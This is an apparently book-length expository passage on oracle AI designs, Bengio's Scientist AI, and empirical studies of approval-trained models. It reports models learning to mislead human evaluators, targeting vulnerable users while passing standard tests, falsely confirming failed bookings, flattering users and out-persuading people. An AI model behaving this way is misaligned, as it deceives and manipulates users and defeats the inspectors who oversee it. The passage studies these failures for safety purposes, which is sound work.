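These designs accept that the oracle has goals and try to make them harmless. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators hope instead to train a system that has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and some means of affecting the world. Its proposed Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but no goals and very limited means of affecting the world.

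The Scientist AI takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. One part of the system generates theories that could explain its data. Another part combines their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. For any consistent question, this procedure has exactly one correct result, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer because of its effects. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a hidden long-term plan to persist.

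The paper also argues that hidden aims would make a theory less likely. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a secret agenda starts out 1,024 (2^10) times less probable than the same theory without one. This is some reassurance about theories, but any real system will only approximate the ideal calculation, and its errors could take other forms.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has since worked out the argument in more detail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts conditions on both the training data and the training process. The data must distinguish facts from things that people have said. For example, the system learns that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and has to estimate separately whether this is true. Developers could then ask what is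 true without getting a prediction of what people would say, which was the problem with the human simulator. The separation should also let the system explain people's goals without adopting them.

The training process must ignore what happens when people use the system's predictions, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. If developers rewarded a system for how accurate its published share forecasts turned out to be, they could teach it to cause crashes. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of past data, so its training would never reward it for causing a crash. Developers also must not choose between two versions of the system by comparing how well their forecasts did in use.

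The trained system can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. For example, it could work out that the fictional company, which would otherwise make 6, will make 10.5 if that is the published forecast. This is an improvement on the counterfactual oracle, which can only describe a world where nobody reads the forecast. Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. A bank might survive if the forecast is that it will survive, and fail if the forecast is that it will fail. Ordinary software around the predictor then chooses the forecast, and therefore the outcome, using rules that people have written and can inspect.

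Their central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of possible predictors that are dangerous before training, measured at the level of accuracy where that share is highest. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

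Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind would take many wrong answers that fit together and all understate the harm. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations seem reasonable, but nobody has measured either number in a real system, and the theorem is of little use without them. The paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. Bengio and colleagues also specify what labelling the data must achieve but not how to do it, and they accept that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

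### When people ask for a plan

A natural objection is that people will ask for plans as well as facts, and searching for a plan that achieves a result is optimisation, whether or not the system cares about the result. This sharpens Yudkowsky's point that answering any question involves optimisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes much of the objection. It says that asking for plans could bring back the dangers that come with goals, even though the system has no reward to pursue, because picking plans that are likely to succeed might work much like maximising a reward.

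Suppose the operators ask for a random plan from among those that every inspector would approve. As in the earlier model, siren worlds could make up a large share of the plans that meet such a strict standard. If so, the system would often return one even if it had no aims and made no mistakes, because the operators' criterion selects for them.

Users could also turn the system into an agent, by accident or on purpose, if they repeatedly asked it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, did what it said, and reported what happened. The system would still only be answering questions, but together it and its users would pursue the goal.

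Bengio and his collaborators reply that people should keep any such search in separate software that they can inspect, and use the predictor to check its results. Before anyone carries out a plan, another copy of the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the plan is to cause harm. People's rules about harm are vague, so the copy would consider every plausible interpretation and reject the plan if the risk was too high under any of them. It could also refuse requests with contradictory or wildly improbable premises, since these make it easier for a clever search to find loopholes.

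This would improve on Armstrong's set-up. If the inspectors of a siren world had an honest predictor that understood the design, they could ask it whether a million people in that world would be in agony, and it would give that a very high probability.

The check is weaker against plans that the predictor misjudges. Suppose ordinary error leads it to pass one harmful plan in 10,000. A search that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and if any of them look better than every good plan, the search will choose one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its scope, along with the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor. The predictor could refuse to answer when it is unsure, which would catch some of these plans but not the ones it is confidently wrong about. *AI Safety* (2026)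 treats the Scientist AI as one component among several, and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it.

The predictor would probably be least useful for judging whether a society is good. Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false, and they say their system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth even if there is one. It could estimate how long people in a proposed society would live, whether they would say they were happy, and how many philosophers in 2100 would approve of the society. Someone would still have to decide how much each answer mattered.

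### Questions these oracles could answer

The safest questions have answers that people can measure fairly soon and that don't change when people hear them. A counterfactual oracle could forecast how much rain will fall in a valley next year. A low-bandwidth oracle could choose which of 32 molecules to test first. A Scientist AI, if it works as intended, could also estimate things that nobody will measure, such as the chance that a dam would fail if someone built it.

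People planning a town could ask an oracle hundreds of such questions and learn whether the site would flood, how many school places they would need, and which water treatment would prevent the most disease. These answers would be very valuable, and the oracle would not need to know what a good life is to give them. But the planners would have to think of the options themselves, and they could not learn from any forecast how much privacy to give up for a lower crime rate.

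They would also have to wait a long time to score some of the answers. If they ask a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle how children who grow up in the town will feel about it at 40, they can't score its answer for four decades. They could reward it sooner for predicting what the children say at ten, but a child who loves the town at ten may have good reasons to resent it at 40.

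## Evidence from AI systems that seek human approval

Chat models provide a small test of Armstrong's argument about superintelligence, because developers train them partly to win people's approval. Researchers have studied two claims that the argument depends on. The first is that training an AI for approval makes its output seem better than it is, which is how a marketing world could turn out badly. The second is that an AI can change people's judgements, as a siren world has to.

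The reward model measurements described earlier support the first claim, but those experiments used a program in place of people. Later studies used human judges.

### People who approved of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after training on human feedback. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

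The training used three rewards. For the stories, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another predicted which chatbot answers ordinary users would prefer. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
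|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

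This looks like strong support for the first claim, but bugs may explain part of the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the study and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that its code cut each story to roughly its first tenth. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code didn't give the reward models the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to sound correct.

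Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on users' preferences with a newer model, and gave both it and its reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training for approval made the model more truthful this time. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They had the computing budget for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

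The critics also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off because they were too long for the model's input. In a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The original team replied in the same post that people with limited time can't check a long document either, so a judge who hasn't read the story is realistic.

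The critics seem right that the story results tell us little about ordinary training. But the reply describes the position of Armstrong's operators rather well, because nobody can read a whole future universe. The oracle would have full information about the world it designed, whereas the model in the experiment had access to only a tenth of the story. Neither team tested the closest match, in which the model has the whole story and its judge has none of it. The programming task comes nearest, since the model usually had the full problem and the reward depended on only two easy tests. In that task, the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose by 18 percentage points after the model was trained.

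The corrected run is encouraging about a different case, where the judge can check the answer against the facts. Training for approval can then produce right answers, much as Bostrom hoped with mathematical proofs.

### Harm that only a few users see

The critics accept that training for approval can go wrong. Carroll had already helped lead a study of approval from a model's own users rather than from paid evaluators, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, in conversations about personal problems, ticket bookings, risky decisions and politics.

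The models had been through safety training and behaved well almost all the time at first. Within a few rounds, they were encouraging users' harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Both behaviors got better ratings than the alternatives.

Williams and colleagues then assumed, more realistically, that only 2% of users discussing personal problems would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the one they had started with.

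An inspector who read 200 of the model's conversations at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. But a tester who talked to the model as an ordinary, independent-minded person could have continued indefinitely without seeing any harm. Nobody had designed the model to hide anything. It behaved harmfully only with users who would approve, and not with people who would have objected. Inspectors could miss the harm in a marketing world for the same reason.

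Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly helped, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but not in every task. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

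The study's weak point is its simulated users. The researchers wrote some of them to reward answers that harmed them, so the study assumed a gap between approval and welfare. It shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit even a small gap of this kind, but it doesn't measure how many real people would reward answers that harm them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using approval from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

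OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

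Before release, automatic tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

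The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new training had rewarded the model for being liked. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become better for them. The testers who felt uneasy were judging it by something the training hadn't targeted, so their opinion deserved more weight than a head count would give it.

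This is the most realistic evidence for the first claim, because a developer was trying to improve a product and got flattery by accident. But it is a poor measurement, because the company had changed several things at once and its account gives no figures for how much flattery the update added or the rollback removed.

The case is also mildly reassuring. The fault became obvious within days, and a different mix of rewards gave a more balanced model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer training and instructions away from flattery. According to a forum copy of that statement, the company also conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting such problems block a release even when the user trial goes well. The operators of an oracle could adopt the same rule.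 But OpenAI learned about the problem by releasing the model to 500 million weekly users and then withdrew it in about a day, which nobody could do with a future designed by an oracle.

### Do people prefer the answers that serve them worse?

Training on users' ratings produces flattery only if users rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), after measuring how common flattery was in 11 models then in use. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

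Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a more critical model. The table shows how flattery changed people's average ratings.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
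| Belief that they were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

A 9% difference in ratings is not large, but training can make use of any consistent difference. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so their study supports the first claim only indirectly. It shows that the incentive exists, and the GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a developer acts on it. The study also supports the second claim, since a short conversation changed how people judged their own behaviour.

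It is harder to say that the flattering answers served people worse. The first experiment used the forum's verdict as the measure of who was right. For the second, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels, and nobody heard the other person's side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Since it is hard to say who was wrong even in a quarrel between two people, inspectors should not expect a clear answer about whether a plan for a whole civilisation would serve people well.

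### How AI changes political opinions

The inspector of a siren world starts by thinking the world is a mistake and ends up loving it, which is a much larger change than becoming more sure of yourself after a quarrel. Experiments on political persuasion are a little closer to this case, because they measure whether an AI can move people towards a view it has chosen for them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them of it. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who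 initially disagreed.

In the British experiments, giving the models personal information about their targets, a method of persuasion many people fear, added only about 0.4 points. The quantity of information in the messages mattered far more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. The effect of personalization isn't settled, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive.

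One part of this study resembles Armstrong's search for the best-looking world. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This supports both claims, because selecting for approval increased approval and reduced accuracy, which nobody was selecting for. The effect was small, though, and in the more advanced commercial models persuasion rose by only about 0.6 points. Choosing from 12 replies is also a very weak search compared with choosing from a trillion worlds.

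Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy elsewhere. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. One version of GPT-4o made fewer accurate claims when it was instructed to persuade with information, with the share falling from 78% to 62%.

The models don't seem to have persuaded people by misinforming them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

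If true claims persuade as well as false ones, being unable to lie would barely limit an oracle's ability to persuade, as long as it had plenty of true things to say, and an oracle describing an entire universe would never run out of them.

### AI against expert persuaders

People have always had to deal with persuasive humans, so it also matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table gives the change in participants' agreement with a political statement, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

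| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

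In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

Averages can hide how many decisions change. Among people who had opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose a committee of nine operators all oppose a proposed world, and each is as easy to persuade as these participants and decides independently. If each has a 48% chance of changing sides, a majority will approve the world about 45% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a majority will approve it about 10% of the time.

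The AI's lead seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so, as in Armstrong's siren world, feeling that they had gained insight was a poor sign that they had.

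### Persuasion that fades

All this supports the second claim, but only for modest changes of opinion in short conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, the effect had faded more slowly, with 36–42% left after one month.

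The fading of an oracle's persuasive effect helps only if people can still reverse their decision. A donor whose enthusiasm wears off has already given the money, and operators who start building a world while still enthusiastic may be unable to stop. A simple precaution would be for operators to finish their inspection, have no contact with the oracle for several months, and then vote. If oracles persuade the way these models do, most of the effect would be gone by then. The precaution might be less useful after an inspection lasting years, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

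Operators could also limit how much and how fast the oracle writes, since these limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of skilled humans. But skilled humans still moved people by 7 to 10 points, and the limits might not affect an oracle that persuades by other means.

A more basic objection is that some of this persuasion may have been teaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Someone who changes their mind after learning true and relevant facts has not obviously been misled and may now be closer to the right answer, so on this view a persuasive AI could make people better judges.

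How far this is true depends on who chooses the facts. In the British experiments, the researchers chose the position first and told the AI to argue for it, so participants mostly heard the facts that favoured it. The debate experiments described earlier suggest that judges do better when they hear from both sides, but Armstrong's operators hear only from the oracle.

The participants also differed from the operators in ways that could make the operators either harder or easier to persuade. The participants were volunteers who earned money for chatting with strangers, typically for 14 minutes, and they had little reason to guard against persuasion. Operators deciding the future of humanity would presumably be more guarded, and could check what they heard with people they trusted. But the participants already knew something about the politics of their own country, which they were discussing,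 while the operators would know only what the oracle told them about a proposed world. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.
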